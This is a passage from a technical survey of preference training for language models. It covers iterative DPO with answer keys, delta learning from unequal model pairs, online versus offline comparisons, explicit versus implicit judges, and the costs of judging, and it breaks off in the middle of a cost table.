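GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy's revisions to those of the initial policy, and to the reference answers, in roughly 70% of comparisons. Those comparisons don't measure the accuracy of SGPO's labels, which is how often a revision beats the answer it revises. SGPO has no step that removes failed revisions. In one example that Lee and colleagues present as an improvement, a user asks for answers of at most 200 words, and the revised response begins by repeating that instruction.

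## Preference pairs without a judge: checked answers and pairs of unequal models

SGPO doesn't rate its pairs, because it assumes that a revision is better than the original. Developers have two more reliable ways to order a pair without rating the responses. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check which responses reach it. If one model is known to be better than another, developers can mark its response as the preferred one for every prompt. Answer checking fits into the usual loop of generating data and training, whereas pairs from two unequal models form a fixed dataset.

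### A round with an answer key

Training on chat preferences often lowered a policy's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained on the problems themselves and took the labels from an answer key. Their policy was Llama 2 70B Chat, and each round went like this:

1. The policy writes 30 responses to each training problem, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer.
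2. A program compares the final answer with the known one.
3. Correct responses become the chosen ones and incorrect responses the rejected ones, with about ten pairs per problem.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO plus an extra term that rewards making the chosen response likely. The previous round's model is the reference.
5. The updated policy answers the same problems again.

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, which produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solutions to the correct responses, so that a problem the policy never solved could still produce pairs.

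People had to supply the answers, so the information still comes from outside the policy. But checking against those answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy's writing changes, whereas a frozen reward model might.

The supply of pairs shrinks as the policy improves, because a problem is useful only if the policy sometimes gets it wrong. A policy that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all 30 attempts right in 74% of rounds, leaving no wrong answer to reject. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in later rounds, hoping for more wrong answers.

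### Why they added a likelihood term

As the comparison with SPPO showed, the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less probable. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, plain DPO did lower the probability of the correct solutions. Their loss adds the average negative log-probability per token of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

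Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens, and Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose a correct solution has 100 tokens and starts with a log-probability of −20, and $\beta$ is 0.1. One update raises the correct solution's log-probability by 10, to −10, and lowers the rejected solution's by 10. Another lowers the correct solution's by 10, to −30, and the rejected solution's by 30. The gap between the log-ratios is 20 in both cases, so the DPO loss is 0.127 for both. The extra term is 0.1 after the first update and 0.3 after the second, so the full loss is lower for the update that makes the correct solution more likely.

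| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 |
| Supervised training on the human solutions | 63.5 |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses | 65.2 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 |

In the first round, training with the combined loss gained 17.5 points, slightly more than the sum of the gains from plain DPO (6.2) and supervised training on the chosen responses (9.6).

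Working in rounds also helped. Accuracy reached 78.0% after two ordinary rounds, but only 74.8% after a single round with twice as many pairs. The gains shrank to half a percentage point by the fourth round, perhaps because every round used the same problems.

The likelihood term also helped on other tests, by varying amounts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the full method raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% in three rounds, while plain DPO left it at 12.4%. On ARC, plain DPO reached 82.8%, only two points below the first round of the full method.

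The term isn't always necessary. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a newer model and more frequent sampling, and it made no difference. In those runs, the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much even without the term.

### Near the scores of reinforcement learning

By 2025, reinforcement learning with checked answers had become the standard way to train reasoning models. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated DPO could match its results with less computation. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they ran six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems, pairing correct responses with incorrect ones.

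The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Models trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning scored between 43.7 and 48.7. Tu and colleagues used four A800 GPUs for about a day, or about four GPU-days, and they estimate that one 80 GB GPU would need two to three days. Training SimpleRL-Zero, one of the reinforcement-learning models, took 32 H100 GPUs a day and a half, or 48 GPU-days.

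The DPO model's saving in computation is clearer than its lead in average score. SimpleRL-Zero averaged 46.9, 1.3 points behind the DPO model. But one of the five tests has only 40 problems, and the DPO model solved three more of them than SimpleRL-Zero did. That difference alone adds 1.5 points to the DPO model's average. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the DPO model scored 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for SimpleRL-Zero.

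Tu and colleagues also compared the answer key with reward models in a single round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. They had trained the reward models partly on labels from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Pairs from checked answers raised the average over four tests from 56.7 to 63.0, and pairs from the reward models raised it to between 62.2 and 64.0. The larger model's labels therefore added at most one point. The best result came from a reward model that scored each step, combined with a rule that rejected responses with high scores but wrong answers.

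The same single round hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 25.4 to 25.7. Lanchantin and colleagues did use checked answers to raise the MATH-500 accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 11 points, but they trained for longer and started from a model that Meta had already tuned. Tu and colleagues think that DPO mostly strengthens behaviors the starting model already has, such as re-evaluating a solution. They also expect DPO to explore too little for long training runs.

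### How often the policy must write new responses

Pang and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of pairs before sampling new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this interval, measured as the number of training steps between updates of the model that writes the responses. They call training *semi-online* when they update this model, but less often than every step. For comparison, they ran GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards responses scoring above their group's average.

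They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics problems and on requests from real chatbot users. A program checked the mathematics answers. The user requests have no answer key, so the reward model Athene-RM-8B picked the best and worst responses.

| Training | Steps between updates | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
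| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The MATH-500 figures have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the online and semi-online methods are practically tied there. All of them beat offline DPO, and because every run used the same answer checker, the improvement came from the fresher responses. With longer intervals, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each training step.

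The win rates in the last column call for more caution. GPT-4 Turbo judged them, and online DPO's score fell from 83.1% to 62.8% when GPT-4o was the judge. Responses also grew longer during the chat training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring longer responses higher.

On mathematics, online training narrowed the range of tokens the policy was likely to choose. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a term to the loss, but found it hard to keep the range stable. A policy that writes nearly the same solution every time gives the method fewer contrasts to learn from.

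### What answer checking leaves out

Many requests have no single correct answer. A program can't check whether advice is tactful or an essay is interesting, and people may disagree about which values a response should reflect. Pang and colleagues say that their recipe requires known answers and that they don't know how it would work on general instructions.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how well training on mathematics or chat requests alone carries over to the other task. Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval LC win rate from 32.0% to 36.2%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on chat requests alone raised it to 62.8% but lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both together reached a 65.6% win rate and 57.3% accuracy. Training on checked answers prevented the drop in mathematics accuracy, but the reward model was still necessary for the chat requests.

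Even on problems with known answers, bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Suppose a policy reasons correctly on 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will be right 70% of the time, and one in seven of its correct responses will contain faulty reasoning that the method then reinforces. Pang and colleagues recognise this problem on ARC and note that accuracy improved anyway. But their test also checks only the final answer, so it can't show whether the reasoning improved.

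*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about how much the correctness of the answers contributes. The researchers had a small model from Nvidia's Nemotron family write solutions to 3,500 problems. They made four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions in the preferred and rejected positions, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on each set. Before this training, the model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Pairs that preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one raised this to 73.0%, and pairs of two incorrect solutions raised it to 71.9%. Even pairs that preferred the incorrect solution to the correct one helped slightly.

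Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That doesn't easily explain the reversed pairs, unless the incorrect solutions were often better reasoned. Some of the gain may come from training on this kind of text, regardless of which solution is labeled as preferred. The differences are also small, and the policy was already strong at mathematics. When Tu and colleagues reversed a growing share of their labels, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell substantially.

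### Letting the better model win

The other method works without an answer key. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer each prompt and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. They called this *delta learning* because the policy learns from the difference (delta) between the two responses. SPIN also decides in advance which response is preferred, but its rejected responses come from the policy. In delta learning, both responses can come from other models, and both can be worse than what the policy would write.

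An experiment shows why this might work. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After supervised training on responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it rose to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1. Supervised training moved the model toward the number of headings in its examples, whereas DPO on the original pairs pushed it toward more headings, far beyond the number in either response.

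Geng and colleagues based their main test on Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models. Its preference data has 271,000 prompts, with responses from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o rated the responses, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting policy, but replaced the responses and ratings with pairs from small models. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

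| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, ordered by GPT-4o | – | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, rated by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Preference data from the best pair of small models worked as well as the original data. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based order on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and replacing that order with GPT-4o's labels didn't raise the average score. A second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, also did about as well with the Qwen pairs (55.0) as with its original preference data (54.8).

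The Qwen 3B model was weak only on average. It scored 63.1% on MATH, about twice the policy's 31.2%, so the policy's rise to 42.6% on that test is less surprising. The Llama pair is a cleaner example because the 3B Llama model scored slightly below the policy on GSM8K (75.7% against 76.0%), and training on its pairs still raised the policy to 81.5%.

The models had also received outside supervision before the experiment. The policy had trained on responses from people and GPT-4o, and the small models had been tuned to follow instructions. Delta learning removes the strong models only from the preference stage.

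The two models also write their responses only once, before training, so the data stays the same while the policy changes. Geng and colleagues ran one version that paired the policy's own responses with those of a smaller model from the same family, always labeling the policy's as preferred. One pass raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.9 to 64.3 on eight benchmarks, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. They didn't repeat the pass with fresh responses.

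### Why two weak models can help a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work for a simple classifier, which sorts points to either side of a boundary. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. Its quality is the cosine of its angle to the true direction, so 1 is a perfect model and 0 is guessing. Write $a_0$ for the student's quality, $a_c$ for the better teacher's and $a_r$ for the worse one's. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, and this helps if

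$$(a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) - a_0\, n > 0$$

The number $n$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If the better teacher shares the student's mistakes more than the worse one does, $n$ is positive and learning from the difference makes those mistakes worse.

A student with a quality of 0.8 classifies about 80% of points correctly, and teachers with qualities of 0.5 and 0.3 classify about 67% and 60% correctly. The first part of the expression is then 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so the student improves as long as $n$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, errors in random directions hardly overlap and $n$ is close to zero. But language models learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes, so their errors are unlikely to be in random directions.

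The experiments also show that preferring a better model's responses doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results generally improved as the quality gap between the two models grew to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. They suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were far better than the policy's own.

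### When size is a misleading label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from the method. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which came from many models and a language-model judge, and on versions that used a single pair of models instead. The original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Six other policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a single pair than from the original data.

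They blame differences in style. If the chosen response always comes from one model and the rejected one from another, the policy can learn to recognise the writer instead of the better response. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be how often each model uses some feature, such as bold text. A classifier that looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, |p_c - p_r|$$

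If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which model wrote a response in the pair from bold text alone is 75% accurate. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

The larger Qwen models wrote the longer response about 82% of the time, so length alone could often identify their responses. But pairs from OLMo 2 models also did badly, even though their responses had almost no difference in length. On GSM8K prompts, formatting alone distinguished the larger model's responses from the smaller one's well for an OLMo 2 pair and perfectly for another pair. This fits the explanation, although Curci and colleagues didn't test it directly by removing the stylistic differences and training again.

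They tested whether drawing responses from more models would help. They sorted models into three tiers and drew each pair from two different tiers, so nine models contributed and no judge compared responses. Three of four policies improved more than with a single pair of models. For example, Gemma 2 2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. All four still gained less than with the original data, so variety accounts for only part of the gap, and the judge may account for some of the rest.

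The conflict between the results of Geng and colleagues and those of Curci and colleagues remains unresolved. The two groups used different policies, model pairs and benchmarks, and Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had matched Tülu 3.

The nine-model experiment also shows that delta learning requires ranking the models in advance. Size is a reasonable guide within one family, but Gemma 2 2B outperforms a Qwen 1.5 model with twice as many parameters. Curci and colleagues therefore ranked the models by their scores on instruction-following, mathematics and coding tests. Those tests needed written checks or answers, so the method still relied on an answer key, but to rank models instead of responses.

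### Combining pairs, and adding the judge back

Mixing several pairs of models doesn't always help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from three model families, and this worked less well than training on the best family alone. When they instead trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, for each family and merged the adapters, the average score on reasoning tests rose by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single family.

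On tasks that involved searching for information, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues switched to a preference loss that also trains on the chosen response directly, much as Pang and colleagues' likelihood term does, and the share returned to 97%.

Lee and colleagues compared delta learning with checked answers. In one set of pairs, they always preferred the response of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to that of a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. In the other, they preferred correct responses from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, to its incorrect ones. DPO on either set improved the Nemotron policy by a similar amount on mathematics. Supervised training on the 7B model's responses made the policy worse, so imitating those responses does not alone explain the gain from DPO.

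A judge was still useful for choosing among such pairs. Lee and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter model rate both responses in each pair on qualities such as whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating differences worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, used both kinds of data for its instruction-following version. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pairs ordered by model and pairs judged by a GPT model improved different skills, and that combining them gave better overall results than either alone. The developers also applied the idea behind delta learning to the judged pairs, using worse rejected responses to widen the gap in quality. Training on the resulting pairs gave significantly better results than training on the preference data for the previous generation, OLMo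 2.

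## Is it the new data or the judge? Controlled comparisons

Iterative training usually beats offline DPO, but many comparisons change the source of the responses and the judge at the same time. A fairer test gives both methods the same labelled pairs. Offline DPO trains the policy on those pairs directly. The iterative method trains a reward model on them, then uses that model to label new responses from the policy.

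In such a test, the iterative method tends to score higher than offline DPO, which is puzzling because its new labels come from a reward model trained only on the old pairs. By the data processing inequality, those labels can't add any information about what people prefer, so offline DPO must be failing to use everything in the pairs. The policy may learn more from text it has just written, or a separate judge may learn more from the pairs than the policy does.

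### How old labels can correct new text

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a good one, a rude one and a rambling one, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The dataset has one pair for this prompt, in which the good response beats the rude one. DPO can lower its loss by cutting the rude response's probability to 0.02 even as the good one's falls to 0.2. The good response is now ten times as likely as the rude one, but the rambling response's probability has risen to 0.78.

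No pair in the fixed dataset corrects this. In an iterative loop, the policy would soon sample the rambling response. If the reward model had learned from other prompts that people dislike rambling, it would score that response below the good one. The new label relies only on preferences learned from the old pairs, but it applies to a mistake that those pairs didn't cover.

### Testing the on-policy explanation

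Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. For each of four public preference datasets, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgment, and used it to relabel the data and decide the final comparisons. The policy and the judge used in the training loop each had 770 million parameters. Online and offline training used the same IPO loss, so the loss could not explain a difference between them.

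Online training beat offline training on all four datasets, even though the group tuned only the offline runs. To find out why, they saved every labelled pair from an online run and shuffled them. Training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result.

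The text and labels were the same in both orders, so the judge can't explain that difference. Rosset and colleagues got a similar result when they shuffled the pairs from three rounds of DNO. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data doesn't have to match the policy exactly, but performance dropped when the pairs were far out of order.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap between online and offline training either. The group took responses from the finished online policy, labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model, and trained a new policy on them offline, but it improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs from two later checkpoints, probably because they were closer to what the policy generated at the start of training. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but didn't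 close it.

The loss did make some difference. When the policy was trained only to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data may matter most when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse response, as DPO and IPO do.

Tang and colleagues also considered whether the separate judge explained the gap. It labelled 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies, used as judges through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. The group doubted that this difference in accuracy was the cause, because offline policies that classified pairs more accurately didn't write better responses. But that result compares policies with one another, so it doesn't show how a loop would perform with labels from a less accurate judge, which the group didn't test.

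### When fresh samples help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of fresh samples depends on how far the policy has to move. They built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length, and trained a reward model on pairs labelled by that reward.

In one task, shorter responses were always better. The SFT model rarely wrote very short ones, and policies learned to write them sooner when they sampled new text more often. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average, which the SFT model already produced, and sampling more often made almost no difference. Fresh samples helped most when the researchers also skewed the preference data so that it overlapped little with the SFT model's own responses.

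Tajwar and colleagues point out that preference labels for chat usually favour responses longer than the SFT model writes. Ordinary chat training therefore resembles the first task, and some of the loop's advantage on chat benchmarks could come from reaching longer answers faster. They did confirm the general pattern on instructions, using a reward model of human preferences as the standard. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy scored higher when its training text was fresher.

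### Changing the judge inside the loop

Zhang and colleagues argue that both studies overlooked the quality of the judge. They ran their own comparison on single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, with about 4,700 training prompts. A reward model based on Mistral 7B served as the standard. It labelled the pairs by sampling from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so roughly 30% of the labels contradicted its own ranking.

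The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Each judge started as a copy of its policy's SFT model and was then trained on the same pairs as offline DPO. The group ran three rounds of the usual loop, with eight responses per prompt.

The group calls this separate judge an *explicit* preference model and the DPO policy's own reward an *implicit* one. When both models picked the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses to test prompts, the explicit model was more accurate for every number of responses. Its probabilities on validation pairs were also closer to the true ones.

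To test whether this mattered in training, they ran the same three rounds with each judge. The next table shows results for the 2.8B policy, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and the dataset's chosen responses. DP3O is the group's offline method, which also uses the explicit judge.

| Method | Responses in training | Source of the preferences | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
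| Offline DPO | fixed dataset | original labels | 63.26 |
| DP3O | fixed dataset | original labels and explicit judge's probabilities | 67.95 |
| Iterative DPO | three rounds of new responses | implicit judge's choices | 66.76 |
| Iterative DPO | three rounds of new responses | explicit judge's choices | 72.69 |
| Iterative DP3O | three rounds of new responses | explicit judge's probabilities | 74.25 |

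Iterative DPO with the explicit judge finished 9.4 points above offline DPO. With the implicit judge, it finished 3.5 points above, so changing the judge accounts for the other 5.9 points, or about 63% of the gap.

Fresh responses still help, and they seem to help more with a better judge. They added 3.5 points without the explicit judge, but 6.3 points when the policy trained on the judge's probabilities (the two DP3O rows). The gap therefore doesn't divide into fixed shares for the data and the judge.

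The comparison also depends on the number of rounds. Iterative DPO with the explicit judge averaged 41.24% after one round and 61.84% after two, and it overtook offline DPO only in the third, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the offline method.

These judges were no larger than their policies. A related paper, *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), argues that the most capable models don't always give much better feedback, and proposes training a weak model on labelled pairs, then using it to label a larger set.

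### Why a separate judge might learn more

Zhang and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. Let $|\mathcal{F}|$ be the number of preference functions that a judge can represent. If one of them is the true function, then after training on $n$ pairs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error in the judge's probabilities is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

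The error here is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With the same number of pairs, a judge that can represent fewer functions has a tighter bound on this error.

The explicit judge reduces a whole response to one score, using about 2,000 parameters in the last layer of the 1.4B model. The implicit judge adds up a log-ratio for every token, and its last layer has about 103 million parameters, so it can fit a set of labels in many more ways.

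The group tested this by replacing the training labels with random ones. After three passes over the data, the implicit judge had memorised almost all of them, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs had risen. The explicit judge's training loss stayed close to what random guessing would give. This difference matters because a judge that memorises wrong labels will not apply the right preferences to new responses.

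The theory is less convincing than the experiment. A looser upper bound doesn't prove that the error is larger, and counting only the last layer's parameters ignores the billion or more in the layers below. The coin-flip test also gave the implicit judge more opportunity to memorise than the main experiments did, because it used three training passes instead of one, and a learning rate ten times as high.

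The learning rate may also confound the main comparison. The paper describes matched settings, but its appendix lists a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the explicit judge and $10^{-6}$ for the policies. If the implicit judge came from a policy trained at the lower rate, it may have done worse partly because it learned less from its single training pass.

### DP3O: using the judge without new responses

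If much of the benefit comes from the judge, a developer might be able to keep the judge and skip the repeated sampling. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) does this in three steps:

1. Train an explicit judge on the fixed pairs.
2. Have it estimate, for each of the same pairs, the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response is better.
3. Train the policy towards a mixture of that probability and the original label.

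Write $p_\theta$ for the policy's own estimate, which comes from its implicit reward. The target $t$ and the loss on each pair are

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -t\log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the judge gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being better, the target is 0.70, so the policy learns a moderate preference where DPO would keep increasing it towards certainty. If the judge gives it only a 20% chance, the target is 0.40, and the policy learns to prefer the response that the dataset marks as rejected. The judge can therefore reverse a label that conflicts with what it learned from the rest of the data.

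Two versions of fixed label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, averaged 54.67% and 58.30% in this experiment, both worse than plain DPO. The benefit of DP3O therefore seems to come from the judge's probabilities for individual pairs. DP3O did worse when the probabilities came from an implicit judge instead.

DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, including the judge, which is about 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO but more than the 0.92 hours for offline DPO. Its average win rate was halfway between those of offline and iterative DPO. Against the SFT model's responses, DP3O nearly matched iterative DPO, winning 82.65% of the time compared with 84.30%. Against the dataset's chosen responses, it won 53.24% of the time compared with 61.09%. Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, but the result against the chosen responses doesn't support that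 well.

With larger policies trained on UltraFeedback, DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 17.6% for Mistral 7B and 19.3% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for offline DPO. The strongest baseline for Mistral was another method that learns from an explicit judge, by matching its differences in score. It reached 16.6%, so DP3O's lead was one point, although the paper describes it as 2.5 points.

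In another test, a prompted Mistral 7B model provided the true preferences, so the explicit judge no longer had the same form as the source of those preferences. The judge still agreed with Mistral on 82.4% of pairs, and the DP3O policy trained on its probabilities beat the reference policy 77.1% of the time. A prompted 2-billion-parameter Gemma model agreed on 52.2% of pairs, and the policy trained with it won 70.4% of the time. After Gemma was fine-tuned as a judge, those figures rose to 68.3% and 74.8%. More accurate judges produced policies that won more often, but accuracy evidently explains only part of the result, since a judge barely better than chance still produced a policy that won 70% of its comparisons.

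### Why implicit rewards beat PairRM

In SPA, Kim and colleagues found that the policy's implicit reward worked better than PairRM, an explicit judge, but the two had learned from different data. PairRM also stayed fixed, while the implicit reward changed with the policy. Zhang and colleagues instead trained both kinds of judge on the same pairs, so their comparison tests which kind learns more from a given dataset.

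A fixed judge isn't necessarily a serious handicap over three rounds, since the explicit judge in the Pythia experiments also stayed fixed. But that judge started as a copy of the policy and was trained on the same kind of conversation that the policy later produced. PairRM was a much smaller model with more varied training data, so its preferences may have transferred less well.

However, different training data can't explain every conflicting result. In the DICE experiments, the implicit reward and the reward model were trained on the same pairs, and the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found.

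The standard used to assess the judges may partly explain the result. Zhang and colleagues compared explicit and implicit judges against a reward model's preferences, which might favour a judge of the same form as the reward model. They also used a prompted model as the standard, but didn't test an implicit judge against it. The policies also differed in size and earlier training. Comparing both judges with human preferences on the same responses would help settle the question.

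### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

A stronger outside judge adds information that the original data lacks, but the policy might have learned the same things by training on the judge's own answers. Sharma and colleagues traced much of the apparent benefit of GPT-4's feedback to the fact that the policies had first been trained on GPT-3.5's answers. They also ran a test in which the same model wrote the training answers and acted as the judge.

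In the matched test, GPT-4 answered 10% of the training prompts, and the policy learned to imitate those answers. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared one of its own answers with one of the policy's, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The control policy trained only by imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

The preference stage added little or nothing over the control for several pretrained models. Using Claude as both teacher and judge gave the same result. The evaluation should have favoured preference training, because the same model, with the same prompt, judged both the training pairs and the finished policies.

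Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with an artificial problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. A student that learns from comparisons of its own answers improves, but it rarely produces an answer as good as the teacher's, so the judge has few such answers to reward. Imitating the teacher works better in this case.

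This explanation is weaker for a loop. Sharma and colleagues used a single pass of DPO, but each further round in a loop would sample from an improved student, whose best answers might eventually be better than the teacher's. They note that preference training could beat imitation if the student's samples included such answers.

Another of their experiments complicates the case for on-policy data. Mistral 7B won 68.5% of its comparisons when trained on preference data that used Llama 7B's responses, and 71.1% when the data used its own. Llama 7B won 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own. With standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points, the source of the responses made little measurable difference, while the choice of model changed the win rate by more than 20 points. However, in this study's usual set-up, one response in every pair came from the teacher, which would have made the two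 datasets more alike.

Tajwar and colleagues see the matched-teacher result as consistent with their own. If the policy already writes the kind of text the judge prefers, it needs to change less, and the training method matters less.

Later evidence only partly supports the criticism. Training DNO's starting policy to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers helped far less than preference training did, so imitation can't always replace preference training. Delta learning also improved a policy that had already trained on GPT-4o's responses, without using a judge to compare the new responses. Preference training can therefore help without a judge stronger than the teacher.

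No one has settled the question for DNO. Tsai and colleagues found that GPT-4o's gold responses contributed to their policy's gains, but they acknowledge that they didn't run a matched-teacher control. The criticism also applies to some of the loops with small or internal judges. The 7-billion-parameter policies of Xiong and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues were trained first on conversations written by ChatGPT, then on preferences that came partly from GPT-4. Training the same starting models on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts would show how much of their improvement required preference training.

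## What judging costs and how it has been reduced

Developers who use an outside judge pay for its verdicts in every round. Let $R$ be the number of rounds, $n$ the number of prompts in each round, and $K$ the number of responses the policy writes per prompt. The cost of a run is then

$$\text{cost} = R\,\big[\,n\,(K\,c_{\text{sample}} + c_{\text{gold}} + c_{\text{judge}}) + c_{\text{train}}\,\big]$$

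Here $c_{\text{sample}}$ is the cost of one response from the policy, $c_{\text{gold}}$ is the cost of one gold response (zero if no teacher writes any), $c_{\text{judge}}$ is the cost of judging all the responses to one prompt, and $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of one round of training. The developer can change $c_{\text{judge}}$ a great deal by choosing how many responses to give the judge at once.

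### One round in numbers

This example assumes a round with 20,000 prompts and five responses to each. The user's prompt and the scoring instructions take up 600 tokens, each response is 500 tokens long, and the judge writes 10 tokens for each score or verdict. Providers often change their prices, so the example uses round figures of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written.

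| How the judge works | Queries | Tokens read per query | Tokens read in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates all five responses together | 20,000 | 3,100 | 62 million | $134 |
| Rates one response at a time | 100,000 | 1,100 | 110 million | $230 |
| Compares every pair once | 200,000 | 1,600 | 320 million | $660 |
| Compares every pair in both orders | 400,000 | 1,600 | 640 million | $1,320 |

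Comparing every pair of the five responses once takes ten times as many queries as rating all five together, but costs only about five times as much because each query is shorter. The cheapest option may not give the best labels. He et al. got more useful scores from a judge that saw one response at a time, which would cost $96 more here.

Written reasons are expensive because the judge has to generate them. If it adds a 100-token justification for each response, the cost of rating all five together rises from $134 to $234. Gold responses are expensive for the same reason. Writing a 500-token gold response to every prompt costs $100, and having the judge read them costs another $20.

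### What the two DNO studies spent

Rosset and colleagues published a cost breakdown for their largest run, which had six rounds of about 100,000 prompts. The next table shows their figures for one round. They gave no price for training, so the training figure is an estimate based on what they paid per GPU-hour for sampling.

| Step | Resources used in one round | Cost |
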